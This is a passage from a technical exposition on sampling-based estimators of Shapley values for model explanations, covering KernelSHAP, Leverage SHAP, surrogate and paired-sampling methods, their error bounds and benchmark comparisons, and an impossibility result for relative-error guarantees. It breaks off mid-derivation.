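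φ_i = Δ/n + Σ_{S with i} (n − s) w(s) v(S) − Σ_{S without i} s w(s) v(S)

The term Δ/n comes from the full and empty coalitions. Now subtract the same formula for another feature j. Coalitions that contain both features or neither cancel, which leaves

φ_i − φ_j = n × [ Σ_{S with i, not j} w(s) v(S) − Σ_{S with j, not i} w(s) v(S) ]

The regression's solution x has the same differences between features. At the minimum, moving a little credit from j to i cannot reduce the error, so the weighted prediction errors have the same sum over the coalitions with i but not j as over those with j but not i. When these sums are set equal, v(none) and the numbers of all other features cancel. The coalitions with i but not j have a total weight of 1/n, because each of the n − 1 sizes contributes C(n − 2, s − 1) × w(s) = 1/(n(n − 1)). This leaves the formula above with x in place of φ. Since x and φ have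 the same differences and the same sum, they are equal.

Different regression weights produce different attributions. LIME, an earlier explanation method that also fits a linear function, sets its weights with an exponential kernel, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) shows that this choice considerably changes how the fit divides nonlinear effects among the features.

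### Solving it from a sample

The full regression needs all 2^n values, so KernelSHAP solves a sampled version.

1. Compute v(none) and v(all).
2. Draw M coalitions at random, each with probability proportional to w(s).
3. Compute v for each coalition drawn.
4. Find the numbers x_i that add up to Δ and minimise the average squared prediction error over the draws. The draws count equally here, because the weights have already determined how often each coalition appears.

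Suppose the draws in the loan example are "income", "income, savings" and "debt". The first gives a target of 0.33 for income, and the other two give targets of 0.01 and −0.05 for debt. The estimates are 0.33 for income, −0.02 for debt and, from the constraint, 0.23 for savings. If the only draws were "income" and "savings, debt", both would give targets only for income, and the regression would have no unique solution.

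Covert and Lee (2020) explained in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the method is hard to analyse because its solution multiplies the inverse of a random matrix, which records which features appear together in the draws, by a random vector of values from the same draws. The estimates converge by the law of large numbers, but Covert and Lee could not establish how fast, or whether the estimates were unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) showed in *Shapley Values* that KernelSHAP cannot be called unbiased, because there is always some chance that the draws do not determine a solution. They also showed that for a large number of draws M, the error is approximately normal, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√M and a covariance that they give explicitly. Their formula matched the actual spread from 256 draws upwards in a simulation with four features, but this was an easy test because four features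 have only 14 coalitions to draw from.

### An error bound for the unbiased version

Covert and Lee avoided the random matrix by replacing it with its expected value, which they could calculate exactly. This turns the estimate into a plain average. With H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), it is

est_i = Δ/n + (2H/n) × average over the draws of [ (n − s) v(S) if i is in S, or −s v(S) if it is not ]

They proved that this version is unbiased and that its variance falls as 1/M, and they used the central limit theorem to construct its confidence intervals. They also proposed to stop sampling once the largest standard deviation is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. As with sampled orderings, the intervals are reliable only once the normal approximation is good.

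A bound for finite samples takes only a few more lines if the model's output lies between 0 and 1. First subtract ½ from every v(S). The positive and negative coefficients cancel, so this does not change the expected estimate, and each term in the average now lies between −H and H. A feature belongs to a random coalition of size s with probability s/n, so the mean square of its term at that size is at most

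(2H/n)² × ¼ × [ (s/n)(n − s)² + ((n − s)/n) s² ] = (H/n)² × s(n − s)

Under KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities, the average of s(n − s) is n(n − 1)/(2H), so the variance of a term is less than H/2. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, then gives a simultaneous guarantee for all n features after

M ≥ (H/ε²) × (1 + 4ε/3) × ln(2n/δ)

calls. The next table compares it with the Hoeffding bound for sampled orderings, for δ = 0.05.

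| Features | Unbiased KernelSHAP, ε = 0.01 | Orderings, ε = 0.01 | Unbiased KernelSHAP, ε = 0.05 | Orderings, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 172,000 | 1.1 million | 7,200 | 43,000 |
| 20 | 240,000 | 2.5 million | 10,100 | 102,000 |
| 30 | 285,000 | 4.1 million | 12,000 | 165,000 |
| 100 | 435,000 | 16 million | 18,300 | 657,000 |
| 1,000 | 804,000 | 212 million | 33,800 | 8.5 million |

H grows like log n, so the number of calls for unbiased KernelSHAP grows like (log n)², whereas the number for sampled orderings grows slightly faster than n. Going from 100 features to 200 more than doubles the calls for sampled orderings but adds only about 23% for unbiased KernelSHAP. The saving comes entirely from using each call for every feature. One random completion per coalition is enough here too, because the proof uses only the range of the outputs. For the marginal and conditional methods,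 v(none) must be estimated separately, but the formula divides the error of that estimate by n. Li and colleagues bounded the Euclidean error of the same estimator using a number of calls proportional to (n log n / ε²) × log(1/δ).

Going from 100 features to 200, for example, more than doubles the calls needed for sampled orderings but adds only about 23% for unbiased KernelSHAP.

In practice, the original KernelSHAP is still much more accurate than the unbiased version. Covert and Lee counted the samples each version needed to reach the same mean squared error when explaining 100 predictions on each of four data sets. The unbiased version needed between 24 and 36 times as many samples on three of the data sets, and about 1,270 times as many on the German credit data. The original's bias was negligible over 250 runs on a census prediction.

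The reason is that the two versions average different quantities. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the main part of the error in both is a weighted average of the gap between v and a simpler function. For KernelSHAP that function is the additive fit, and for the unbiased version it is zero, so the unbiased version's noise depends on the size of v. Adding 1,000 to every output would not change any Shapley value, but it would make Covert and Lee's unbiased estimates far noisier. Subtracting ½, as in the proof above, removes only the noise caused by a constant offset. If v is additive, KernelSHAP returns the exact values as soon as its draws determine a solution, while the unbiased version still has sampling error.

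### Leverage SHAP

When Musco and Witter presented Leverage SHAP at ICLR 2025, they knew of no strong finite-sample guarantee for KernelSHAP. They obtained such a guarantee for Leverage SHAP, which changes KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities.

A data point's leverage score measures its influence on a regression by how much the fitted value at that point rises when the observed value there rises by 1. For a row a of a matrix A, the score is a(AᵀA)⁺aᵀ, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. Sampling rows in proportion to their leverage scores is a standard way to solve a very large regression approximately, but computing the scores normally requires processing the whole matrix, and KernelSHAP's matrix has 2^n − 2 rows.

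Musco and Witter proved that the leverage score of a coalition is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of its size. They used matrix algebra, but the result also follows from the formula for φ_i above. Raising v(S) by 1 raises the Shapley value of each of the s members of S by (n − s) w(s). The fitted value of S is v(none) plus the Shapley values of its members, so it rises by s(n − s) w(s) = 1/C(n, s), which is the leverage score.

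Each size then has the same total score, so Leverage SHAP picks a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large coalitions more often. With 20 features, coalitions of size 1 or 19 make up 30% of KernelSHAP's draws and 11% of Leverage SHAP's, while those of size 10 make up 3% and 5%, respectively. Because Leverage SHAP does not sample in proportion to w(s), it reweights the draws in the regression to compensate.

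Musco and Witter proved that after an expected

O( n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) )

calls, the estimates add up to Δ and, with probability at least 1 − δ, their weighted squared prediction error over all coalitions is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The two terms correspond to two steps of the proof. With about n log(n/δ) calls, the sampled regression measures the difference between any two candidate vectors to within a constant factor, so it has a unique solution and cannot confuse a bad candidate with a good one. The other n/(εδ) calls limit the noise that comes from the part of v that no additive function can fit. *PolySHAP* (2026), a later estimator that adds interaction terms to the regression, has a bound of the same form with the number of terms in place of n.

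The failure probability appears as 1/δ rather than as a logarithm because the second step bounds only the average squared noise and then applies Markov's inequality. Repeating the whole procedure about 8 ln(1/δ) times, with a failure probability of 1/4 each time, can make the dependence logarithmic. The final answer is an estimate that lies within twice the promised distance of more than half of the others. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is within three times the promised distance of the truth. Repetition helps when δ is one in a million, but not when it is 5%.

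### From prediction error to Shapley values

Users want to know the error in the Shapley values rather than in the predictions. If the entries of a vector x sum to Δ, its weighted prediction error exceeds the minimum by exactly ‖x − φ‖²/n, where ‖ ‖ is Euclidean length. This holds because the coalitions with i but not j always have a total weight of 1/n, so the weighted prediction error rises equally fast in every direction. Let R be the minimum, which the true Shapley values φ attain. If the weighted prediction error of x is at most (1 + ε)R, then ‖x − φ‖² ≤ εnR.

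Musco and Witter state this result relative to the length of the true vector. Writing φ̃ for the estimate, their corollary is

‖φ − φ̃‖² ≤ εγ‖φ‖², where γ = nR / Σ (φ_i − Δ/n)²

The numerator of γ measures how badly the best additive function fits v, and the denominator measures how far the Shapley values are from equal shares. If v is additive and the shares are not all equal, γ is zero. In the loan example, the prediction errors in absolute value are 0.03 for four coalitions and 0.06 for the other two. This gives R = 0.0018 and γ = 0.0054/0.0608, or about 0.09.

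Computing γ requires all 2^n values of the value function, so Musco and Witter measured it only on small data sets. Over 100 predictions per data set, the median γ was 0.30 for California housing prices, 0.32 for diabetes and 0.40 for census incomes, and at least three quarters of the values were below 1 on every data set. With γ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the bound limits the error to 17% of the vector's length. In a separate experiment, they constructed value functions with different γ. The relative error of all the regression methods grew with γ, so the dependence on γ is not just an artefact of the proof. For some value functions, γ is exponentially large in n.

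The corollary bounds the error relative to the length of the whole vector, so, as noted earlier, all of the error may fall on a single small feature. In the loan example, a bound of 10% of the vector's length is about 0.04. Tightening it to 0.005, which is 25% of the size of debt's value, means reducing the squared error by a factor of 63, and the n/(εδ) term rises by the same factor. Choosing that ε would also require knowing the size of debt's value in advance.

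### How accurate Leverage SHAP is in tests

Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight data sets from the SHAP library. The models were ensembles of 100 decision trees, for which a specialised algorithm, Tree SHAP, can compute the exact values. They tried budgets from 5n to 160n calls, doubling each time, with 100 runs for each setting. The table shows the mean squared error at 10n calls, divided by ‖φ‖². "Library KernelSHAP" is the SHAP library's optimised version. Like Leverage SHAP, it draws each coalition together with its complement and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

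| Data set | Plain KernelSHAP | Library KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (8 features) | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.00025 |
| Adult (12 features) | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.0042 |
| Communities (about 100 features) | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

On the Communities data set, the square root of the typical squared error is 34% of the vector's length for plain KernelSHAP, 15% for the library version and 12% for Leverage SHAP. Averaged over all data sets and budgets where sampling was necessary, Leverage SHAP had half the squared error of the library version.

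Much of the gain over plain KernelSHAP comes from pairing each coalition with its complement, not from the leverage scores. On Communities, pairing alone reduced KernelSHAP's error from 0.118 to 0.026, and switching to leverage sampling reduced it further to 0.014. On California, the switch made little difference, and most of the remaining gain came from avoiding repeated draws. The tested code fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance, while the proof assumes independent random draws. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds for this version but have not proved it.

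### The first bounds for KernelSHAP itself

*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) proves finite-sample bounds for the original KernelSHAP, its unbiased version and Leverage SHAP within a single framework. In this framework, a user chooses the sampling probabilities, whether to sample with replacement, and whether to solve the sampled regression or take a weighted average.

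For the regression, let r(S) be the prediction error of the true Shapley values on coalition S, and let q(S) be the leverage score of S divided by the probability of drawing it. The Euclidean error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

O( V/(δε²) + q_max log(n/δ) )

calls, where V = Σ_S q(S) × n w(s) r(S)² and q_max is the largest q(S). This ε is in units of the model's output. For leverage sampling, q(S) is n − 1 for every coalition, so V is (n − 1)nR and the result agrees with Musco and Witter's. For KernelSHAP's own probabilities, q(S) is (2H/n) × s(n − s), which is small for very small and very large coalitions and reaches about nH/2 in the middle. The weighted average has a similar bound without the second term, but V then contains the values themselves, less a chosen multiple of the coalition's size, instead of the prediction errors.

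Chen and colleagues showed that, under a mild technical condition, the ratio of V between two sampling rules equals the ratio of their mean squared errors for large samples. How the rules compare therefore depends on which coalitions the additive model fits poorly. They also studied a compromise that samples in proportion to the geometric mean of the two sets of probabilities. For 100 features, the formulas give the following values of V relative to leverage sampling.

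| Sampling rule | Least favourable v | Most favourable v |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | 2.6 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean | 1.4 | 0.29 |

KernelSHAP's probabilities thus increase the number of calls needed by at most a factor of order log n and can reduce it by a factor of order n/log n. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the reduction with a constructed model in which v differs from an additive function only on coalitions with very few features or nearly all of them. On their tabular data sets, the three rules performed similarly, with leverage sampling usually slightly ahead. The choice between regression and weighted average mattered far more. With 16,384 calls and leverage sampling on the Communities data, the median relative squared error was 0.012 for the weighted average and 0.000008 for the regression.

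They also tested random forests that classify images, using pixels as features. This version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had 64 features, and CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, had 3,072. The table shows squared error relative to ‖φ‖², averaged over ten images.

| Data set and calls | Weighted average | Regression | Library KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 0.153 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
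| MNIST, 100,000 | 0.00080 | 0.00007 | 0.00009 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 61 | 1.2 | 1.8 million |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 2.9 | 6.6 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

On CIFAR-10, all three methods did worse at 10,000 calls than an estimate of zero for every feature, which would score exactly 1. The theorem gives a reason for the regression's poor result. Its second term requires a multiple of n log n calls, and n log n is about 25,000 for 3,072 features. With fewer calls, the draws may barely determine a solution, and small prediction errors can become large errors in the Shapley values. The weighted average has no such threshold, and its error fell steadily in proportion to 1/M. Even at 100,000 calls, the rank correlation between the regression's estimates and the true values was only 0.69 on CIFAR-10, whereas on MNIST it was 0.99 after 500 calls.

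Users cannot calculate these bounds for their own model because V depends on values of v that they have not computed, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. However, they can use the range of the model's output to bound the worst case. If the output runs from 0 to 1, giving every feature an equal share predicts each coalition's value to within 1, so nR is at most 2H. With the constants in the proof, leverage sampling then needs 8.6 million calls to guarantee a Euclidean error of at most 0.05 for 20 features at δ = 5%, eight times as many as exact enumeration. If nR were known to be only 0.01, about 12,000 calls would be enough. The unbiased version guarantees an error of at most 0.05 for each of the 20 features after 10,100 calls, whatever the model, although KernelSHAP's actual error after the same number of calls will usually be much smaller.

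## Cutting the number of model calls with better sampling and surrogate models

Regression estimators already use every model call to estimate the Shapley values of all the features. Researchers have tried to reduce the number of calls further with two goals. One is to lower the number of calls that guarantees a given error for every value function with bounded output. That number depends on the worst function, whose values may follow no pattern. The other is to achieve a low mean squared error on the function at hand, which usually has plenty of structure to exploit. A method can cut the error on ordinary models a hundredfold without improving the worst case.

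Chebyshev's inequality turns a low mean squared error into an error bound, but users do not know the mean squared error for their own model. The number of model calls also again grows as 1/δ.

### Bounding the error vector as a whole

Suppose an estimator draws a coalition size s with probability q_s and then a random coalition S of that size. For each feature i it records

v(S) / (q_s × s) if i is in S, and −v(S) / (q_s × (n − s)) if it is not

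The estimate is Δ/n plus the average of the records, where Δ is v(all) − v(none). Unbiased KernelSHAP is the case where q_s is proportional to 1/(s(n − s)).

The best choice of q_s for the worst case follows from the length of the records. If |v(S)| is at most C, the n records from one draw form a vector whose squared length is at most C² n / (q_s² s(n − s)). Its mean over the sizes is at most

C² n × Σ_s 1 / (q_s s(n − s))

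By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is smallest when q_s is proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)). Its minimum is D = (Σ_s 1/√(s(n − s)))², which is below π² for every n. This choice of q_s is the compromise between KernelSHAP's probabilities and leverage sampling that Chen and colleagues tested.

In *One Sample Fits All*, Li and Yu (2024) had already derived these probabilities for their estimator OFA (one-for-all). They bounded the error of each feature separately. If the Euclidean error is at least ε, some feature's estimate must be off by at least ε/√n, so a union bound over features and coalition sizes gives a guarantee after (4nDC²/ε²) ln(8n²/δ) calls. OFA also keeps a separate average for every feature and coalition size, about 2n² numbers, which lets it compute many values related to the Shapley value from one sample.

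Li and colleagues removed the n from the logarithm with the whole-vector inequality mentioned earlier. It concerns the average of M independent random vectors with mean zero and mean squared length at most σ². The chance that the average is longer than ε is at most 2 exp(−Mε²/(4σ²)), provided ε is not too large. The number of dimensions does not appear. Applied to the estimator above, it guarantees a Euclidean error of at most ε after

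(4nDC²/ε²) ln(2/δ)

calls, and the estimator has to store only n running averages. Because D stays below π² and C is fixed, this is O((n/ε²) log(1/δ)).

Li and colleagues built the algorithm Adalina on this result. It also subtracts the running average of the outputs from each v(S) to reduce the noise from a constant offset. The best constant to subtract is the mean output over the sampling distribution, which Adalina estimates from the same calls. Adalina's mean squared error exceeds the error with the best constant by a term that shrinks as 1/M². However, its proven number of calls is higher, at (36nDC²/ε²) ln(4/δ). The next table shows the results of the three formulas for an output between 0 and 1 (so that C is ½ after subtracting ½), a Euclidean error of 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

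| Features | OFA | Fixed shift of ½ | Adalina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 364,000 | 182,000 | 1.95 million |
| 100 | 4.0 million | 1.2 million | 13 million |
| 1,000 | 67 million | 14 million | 147 million |

At this tolerance, OFA's bound also holds only if the user fixes the number of draws of each size in advance. Adalina's guarantee has a better growth rate, but it needs fewer calls than OFA's only above roughly 29 million features. The fixed shift gives the better guarantee, and adaptivity only lowers the average error.

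Adalina does not always have the lowest average error when estimating Shapley values. Li and colleagues tested it on 12 data sets with 32 to 3,072 features and found that unbiased KernelSHAP could be significantly more accurate. The version of unbiased KernelSHAP they tested subtracts a multiple of the coalition's size from the outputs, which it follows better than a constant does. They proved that subtracting any function of the size introduces no bias.

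### Sampling only what a surrogate misses

One can subtract much more than a function of the size. A surrogate h is a simpler function fitted to v whose Shapley values can be computed exactly. Shapley values of sums add up, so

φ_i(v) = φ_i(h) + φ_i(v − h)

and only the last term needs sampling. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, turned this identity into a general method.

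A crude surrogate for the loan example is h = 0.30 + 0.30 for income + 0.30 for savings, which leaves out debt. Its Shapley value for debt is 0, whereas the true value is −0.02. With three features, the best sampling probabilities make all six coalitions equally likely. The table shows the estimate for debt from each possible draw.

| Coalition drawn | v | Estimate without h | h | v − h | Estimate with h |
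|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 0.63 | −0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| savings | 0.62 | −0.44 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| debt | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| income, savings | 0.83 | −1.48 | 0.90 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| income, debt | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| savings, debt | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.60 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| **Average** | | **−0.02** | | | **−0.02** |

Both columns of estimates average exactly −0.02, but their standard deviations are 0.84 and 0.075. The surrogate therefore reduces the number of calls needed for a given accuracy by a factor of 128. A bad surrogate makes the estimates less accurate but does not bias them. If h credited debt with +0.50, which is badly wrong, the average would still be −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.42.

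This holds only if the draws used to correct h were not also used to fit it. A flexible model fits its own training points too closely, so the residuals there are too small, and so is the correction. Witter and colleagues avoid this by cross-fitting. They split the draws into ten parts, fit h on nine, correct it on the tenth, and average the results over all ten choices of the held-out part. For surrogates made of decision trees, cross-fitting was more accurate than using all draws for both steps in 90 of 112 comparisons. For additive surrogates, it made almost no difference. An additive surrogate fitted and corrected on the same draws gives exactly the Leverage SHAP estimate, because the correction is zero.

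*PolySHAP* uses polynomial surrogates, in which a coefficient counts only when all the features in its term are present. The Shapley values of such a polynomial are easy to compute, since the features in each term share its coefficient equally. The loan model happens to be such a polynomial:

v = 0.30 + 0.33 income + 0.32 savings − 0.05 debt − 0.12 (income and savings) + 0.06 (income and debt)

Debt gets −0.05 plus half of 0.06, which is −0.02. Unlike trees, the polynomials need no separate correction to be consistent. *PolySHAP* proves that a regression on all coalitions returns the exact Shapley values of v, whichever interactions it includes. The difficulty is that the regression needs more model calls than it has terms, and including all interactions of up to three features gives 1,350 terms for 20 features and about 167,000 for 100.

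### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Most good estimators draw coalitions in pairs, S together with all the features outside S, written Sᶜ. To see what this achieves, split v into an odd and an even part:

v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] / 2, v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)] / 2

The even part does not affect any Shapley value. If P is the set of features before i in one ordering, then in the reversed ordering i joins the features that used to come after it. An even function has equal values on complements, so the change when i joins in the reversed ordering is v_even(P) − v_even(P ∪ {i}), the opposite of the change in the original ordering. The two changes cancel, so the average over all orderings is zero.

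*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proved that pairing splits the regression into two separate problems, one for the even part and one for the odd part. The even problem doesn't affect the estimates. This explains why paired estimators are exact when v has no interactions among three or more features, as Mayer and Wüthrich had shown earlier. The odd part of a two-feature interaction is additive, so an additive regression can fit it perfectly. In the loan example, the ordering "savings, income, debt" gives changes of +0.32, +0.21 and +0.01, and the reversed ordering gives +0.20, +0.39 and −0.05. Their averages are 0.26, 0.30 and −0.02, which are the exact Shapley values.

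*PolySHAP* proves that with pairing, an additive regression gives the same estimates as one that includes all two-feature interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues extended this result to every odd order. For example, with pairing, adding four-feature interactions to a regression that already includes all three-feature interactions doesn't change the estimates.

Pairing also has a cost, because each pair takes two calls. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that it never increases KernelSHAP's large-sample variance for the same number of draws, but this comparison gives the paired version twice as many calls. For the same number of calls M, let r be the prediction error of the additive fit, with odd and even parts. The variance without pairing is proportional to

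(mean of r_odd² + mean of r_even²) / M

and with pairing it is proportional to 2 × (mean of r_odd²) / M, with the same weights in each mean. Pairing therefore helps only if the even part of the error is larger than the odd part. At worst, it doubles the variance.

The earlier rule that returns 1 for coalitions with an odd number of features shows both extremes. With 20 features, each coalition has the same value as its complement, so v is even and the paired regression returns the exact answer, zero for every feature. With 21 features, v(Sᶜ) = 1 − v(S), so the second call of each pair provides no new information.

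Li and colleagues derived a similar condition for weighted averages. Pairing is certain to help these averages when v never changes sign, because it also cancels noise from the overall level of the outputs. Their experiments confirmed that pairing can hurt when v takes both signs. In Fumagalli and colleagues' benchmarks, paired sampling was more accurate than unpaired sampling on every data set, so the even part of the error is evidently large in many real models.

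Their own estimator, OddSHAP, fits only odd terms. Each term is a function that equals +1 if S contains an even number of the features in a set T, and −1 if it contains an odd number. Such a function is odd exactly when T has an odd number of features. OddSHAP first fits boosted decision trees to the paired draws to find the most important odd interactions, then runs the regression with these and the single-feature terms. It allows about one term for every ten model calls. With fewer than ten calls per feature, it returns the Shapley values of the trees.

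### A shared error term and what it is good for

The surrogate adjustment also describes estimators that don't use it explicitly. Liu and colleagues showed that many other estimators have the same leading error described earlier for KernelSHAP, a weighted average of v − h minus its expected value. In stratified estimators such as OFA, the averages within each stratum implicitly define h. Two estimators with the same sampling probabilities and the same h therefore have almost the same mean squared error, however different their formulas look.

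Liu and colleagues proved that for bounded outputs the leading term dominates once the number of calls exceeds a constant multiple of n log n for OFA, n (log n)² for Leverage SHAP and n (log n)⁴ for KernelSHAP, all of which grow far more slowly than 2^n. The result assumes that h does not fit v almost perfectly, because a near-perfect fit would make the leading term vanish. For 100 features, the three expressions are about 460, 2,100 and 45,000, but the constants are unspecified, so a user cannot check whether a given number of calls is enough.

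Their method, EASE (efficiency-aware surrogate-adjusted estimator), chooses both the sampling probabilities and h to make the leading term small:

1. Spend 20% of the calls on a pilot sample.
2. Alternate between fitting h and adjusting the probability of each coalition size, with more draws where the weighted residuals are large.
3. Draw the remaining coalitions with the new probabilities.
4. Refit h on half of the draws, correct it on the other half, then swap the halves and average.

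On six real benchmarks, the method had the lowest error over most of the range up to 200 calls per feature. Its advantage was clearest in two tasks that valued training data from the 50 US states and in explaining a vision transformer. The advantage was smaller for three random forests on tabular data, where an additive h already captured most of v, so better sampling could improve little.

More recent methods choose each coalition based on the previous results. *ShaplEIG* (2026) updates a probabilistic surrogate after every call and picks the coalition expected to be most informative about the Shapley values. *ShapleyOG* (2026) uses a surrogate restricted to odd functions. It contrasts its approach with schemes such as leverage and paired sampling, which distinguish coalitions at most by size. As with the adaptive schemes described earlier, the bounds for independent samples do not apply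 to these methods.

### How much accuracy the surrogates add

Witter and colleagues compared estimators on eight data sets with 40 model calls per feature. The root mean squared error, relative to the length of the true vector of Shapley values, was 3.8% for sampled orderings, 3.0% for KernelSHAP, 2.1% for Leverage SHAP and 1.2% for the tree surrogate. In squared error, the tree surrogate was 3.4 times as accurate as Leverage SHAP on average, but it was about 280 times as accurate on the NHANES health data and slightly worse on a real-estate data set. The models for the four largest data sets, including NHANES, were random forests, which a tree surrogate is well suited to imitate.

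Fumagalli and colleagues ran a wider comparison with about 100 model calls per feature. The table gives the mean squared error divided by Leverage SHAP's, so values below 1 are better. "Polynomial" is *PolySHAP* with all interactions of up to three features, which needed too many terms for the larger problems.

| Explained model (features) | Orderings | Polynomial | Corrected trees | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
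| DistilBERT, text (14) | 8.1 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Real estate (15) | 16 | 0.0009 | 0.04 | 0.0015 |
| Vision transformer (16) | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 3.4 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| NHANES (79) | 5.6 | – | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Crime (101) | 3.6 | – | 0.75 | 0.17 |

Surrogates bring large gains on most of these problems, but the tree method that beats Leverage SHAP on five of them has nine times Leverage SHAP's error on the breast cancer data. The gains on the two neural networks are also much smaller than the best gains on tabular data.

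The comparison included a design that assumes no interactions among five or more features. It had the lowest error on the breast cancer data, about a seventh of OddSHAP's. On DistilBERT and the vision transformer, where such interactions matter, it did worse than sampled orderings. Without a correction, the error of such a method depends on whether its assumption holds, which cannot be checked from its own estimates.

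### Turning a good fit into an error bound

Users cannot work out from these results how far off their own estimates may be. The theorem of Witter and colleagues bounds the Euclidean error by a weighted sum of squared residuals over all 2^n coalitions, which is as hard to compute as the Shapley values. The guarantees for polynomial regression have the same problem. The experiments with OddSHAP and EASE measured average errors on models whose true Shapley values were known or closely approximated.

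However, a user can obtain a computable bound by keeping some calls for the correction alone. Once h is fixed, fresh independent draws turn the correction into an ordinary sample average, and the empirical Bernstein bound from earlier applies to it. Suppose the draws use KernelSHAP's probabilities and |v − h| never exceeds B, which one can check from the ranges of v and h. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all features at once,

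|est_i − φ_i| ≤ √(2 V_i L / M) + 28 H B L / (3(M − 1)), with L = ln(4n/δ)

Here M is the number of fresh calls, V_i is the sample variance of feature i's corrections, and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). Every quantity is known after the run.

For 20 features, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and residuals of about 0.03, this guarantees an error of at most 0.01 after about 30,000 fresh calls, compared with 240,000 for unbiased KernelSHAP without a surrogate. For an error of at most 0.05, it needs about 5,300 fresh calls instead of 10,100. The reduction is smaller because the last term does not shrink with the variance. The counts for the surrogate method exclude the calls used to fit h.

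The surrogate can be a polynomial, a set of trees or the output of OddSHAP, and the bound stays valid even if the surrogate fits badly. But if each v(S) is an average over random completions and the user estimates it with only one call per coalition, the randomness of the completions remains in the residuals, and no surrogate that depends only on S can remove it.

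## Why relative error cannot be guaranteed in general

The guarantees so far limit the error either in units of the model's output or relative to the length of the whole vector of Shapley values. A relative guarantee for every feature is much harder, because the allowed error shrinks with the feature's Shapley value. An algorithm that only queries the model would need exponentially many calls to guarantee this for every value function. Unless NP = RP, reading the model's description does not help in general either, though it does for some families of models.

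### One hidden coalition

Let v be 0 on every coalition except one, T, which contains s of the n features, and let v(T) = 1. The first s places of a random ordering hold exactly the members of T with probability 1/C(n, s). When they do, the last member to arrive raises the output from 0 to 1, and the next feature lowers it to 0 again. Each member is equally likely to be the last, and each outsider is equally likely to be the next, so

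φ_i = 1 / (s × C(n, s)) if i is in T, and −1 / ((n − s) × C(n, s)) if it is not

With 20 features and s = 10, C(n, s) is 184,756 and the values are about ±5.4 × 10^(−7).

The Shapley values of the function that is 0 everywhere are all zero. An algorithm that guarantees a relative error below 100% must return exactly zero for this function and a nonzero value for v. It must therefore tell the two functions apart, which it can do only by querying T.

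Random guessing does not get around this. Suppose an algorithm makes at most Q calls and has failure probability δ, and choose T at random among the coalitions of size s. Until the algorithm queries T, every answer is 0, so it behaves exactly as it would on the zero function. The chance that its queries include T is at most Q/C(n, s). On the zero function it returns all zeros with probability at least 1 − δ, so on v it does so with probability at least 1 − δ − Q/C(n, s). All zeros is a failure on v, so this probability cannot exceed δ. Hence

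Q ≥ (1 − 2δ) × C(n, s)

For 20 features, s = 10 and δ = 0.05, that is about 166,000 calls. If T can have any size from 1 to n − 1, the same argument gives (1 − 2δ)(2^n − 2), or about 944,000 calls. Exact enumeration takes 1.05 million, so an algorithm with a relative guarantee can save at most a tenth of those calls. With 100 features, such an algorithm needs more than 10^30 calls. The argument does not rely on any unproved assumption about complexity classes.

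A looser tolerance does not help, because Q does not depend on ε. Musco and Witter state the problem for estimates that may be too large or too small by any constant factor. However large that factor is, the estimate must be zero when the true value is zero. The problem disappears at a relative error of 100%, but only because an algorithm can then return zero for every feature of every model.

Here, sampling orderings gives estimates that are either zero or far too large in magnitude. With 1,000 orderings, the chance that any of them passes through T is about 0.5%. If none does, every estimate is zero. If one does, one member of T gets an estimate of 0.001, about 1,850 times its true value, and one non-member gets −0.001. In both cases, every estimate is within 0.01 of the true value.

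The function's nonzero output is hard to find because adding a single feature to T switches the output back to 0. If v were 1 on every coalition that contains T, each of the ten members would have a Shapley value of 0.1. In every ordering, one of them would raise the output from 0 to 1, so a few thousand sampled orderings would estimate their values well.

### How this fits with the regression bound

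Leverage SHAP bounds the Euclidean error relative to the length of the true vector, ‖φ − φ̃‖² ≤ εγ‖φ‖², using a number of calls that grows only slightly faster than n. This does not contradict the impossibility result because the bound also depends on γ, which measures how badly the best additive function fits v. One can calculate γ exactly for the hidden coalition.

Take the all-zero vector as an estimate. It has the correct sum, because v(all) − v(none) = 0. It predicts 0 for every coalition and is wrong only on T, so its weighted squared prediction error is the weight of T, 1/(s(n − s)C), where C is short for C(n, s). As shown earlier, this exceeds the minimum R by exactly ‖φ‖²/n. Adding up the squares of the Shapley values gives

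‖φ‖²/n = (1/n) × [ s/(sC)² + (n − s)/((n − s)C)² ] = 1 / (s(n − s)C²)

Subtracting this from the weight of T gives R = (C − 1)/(s(n − s)C²), and therefore

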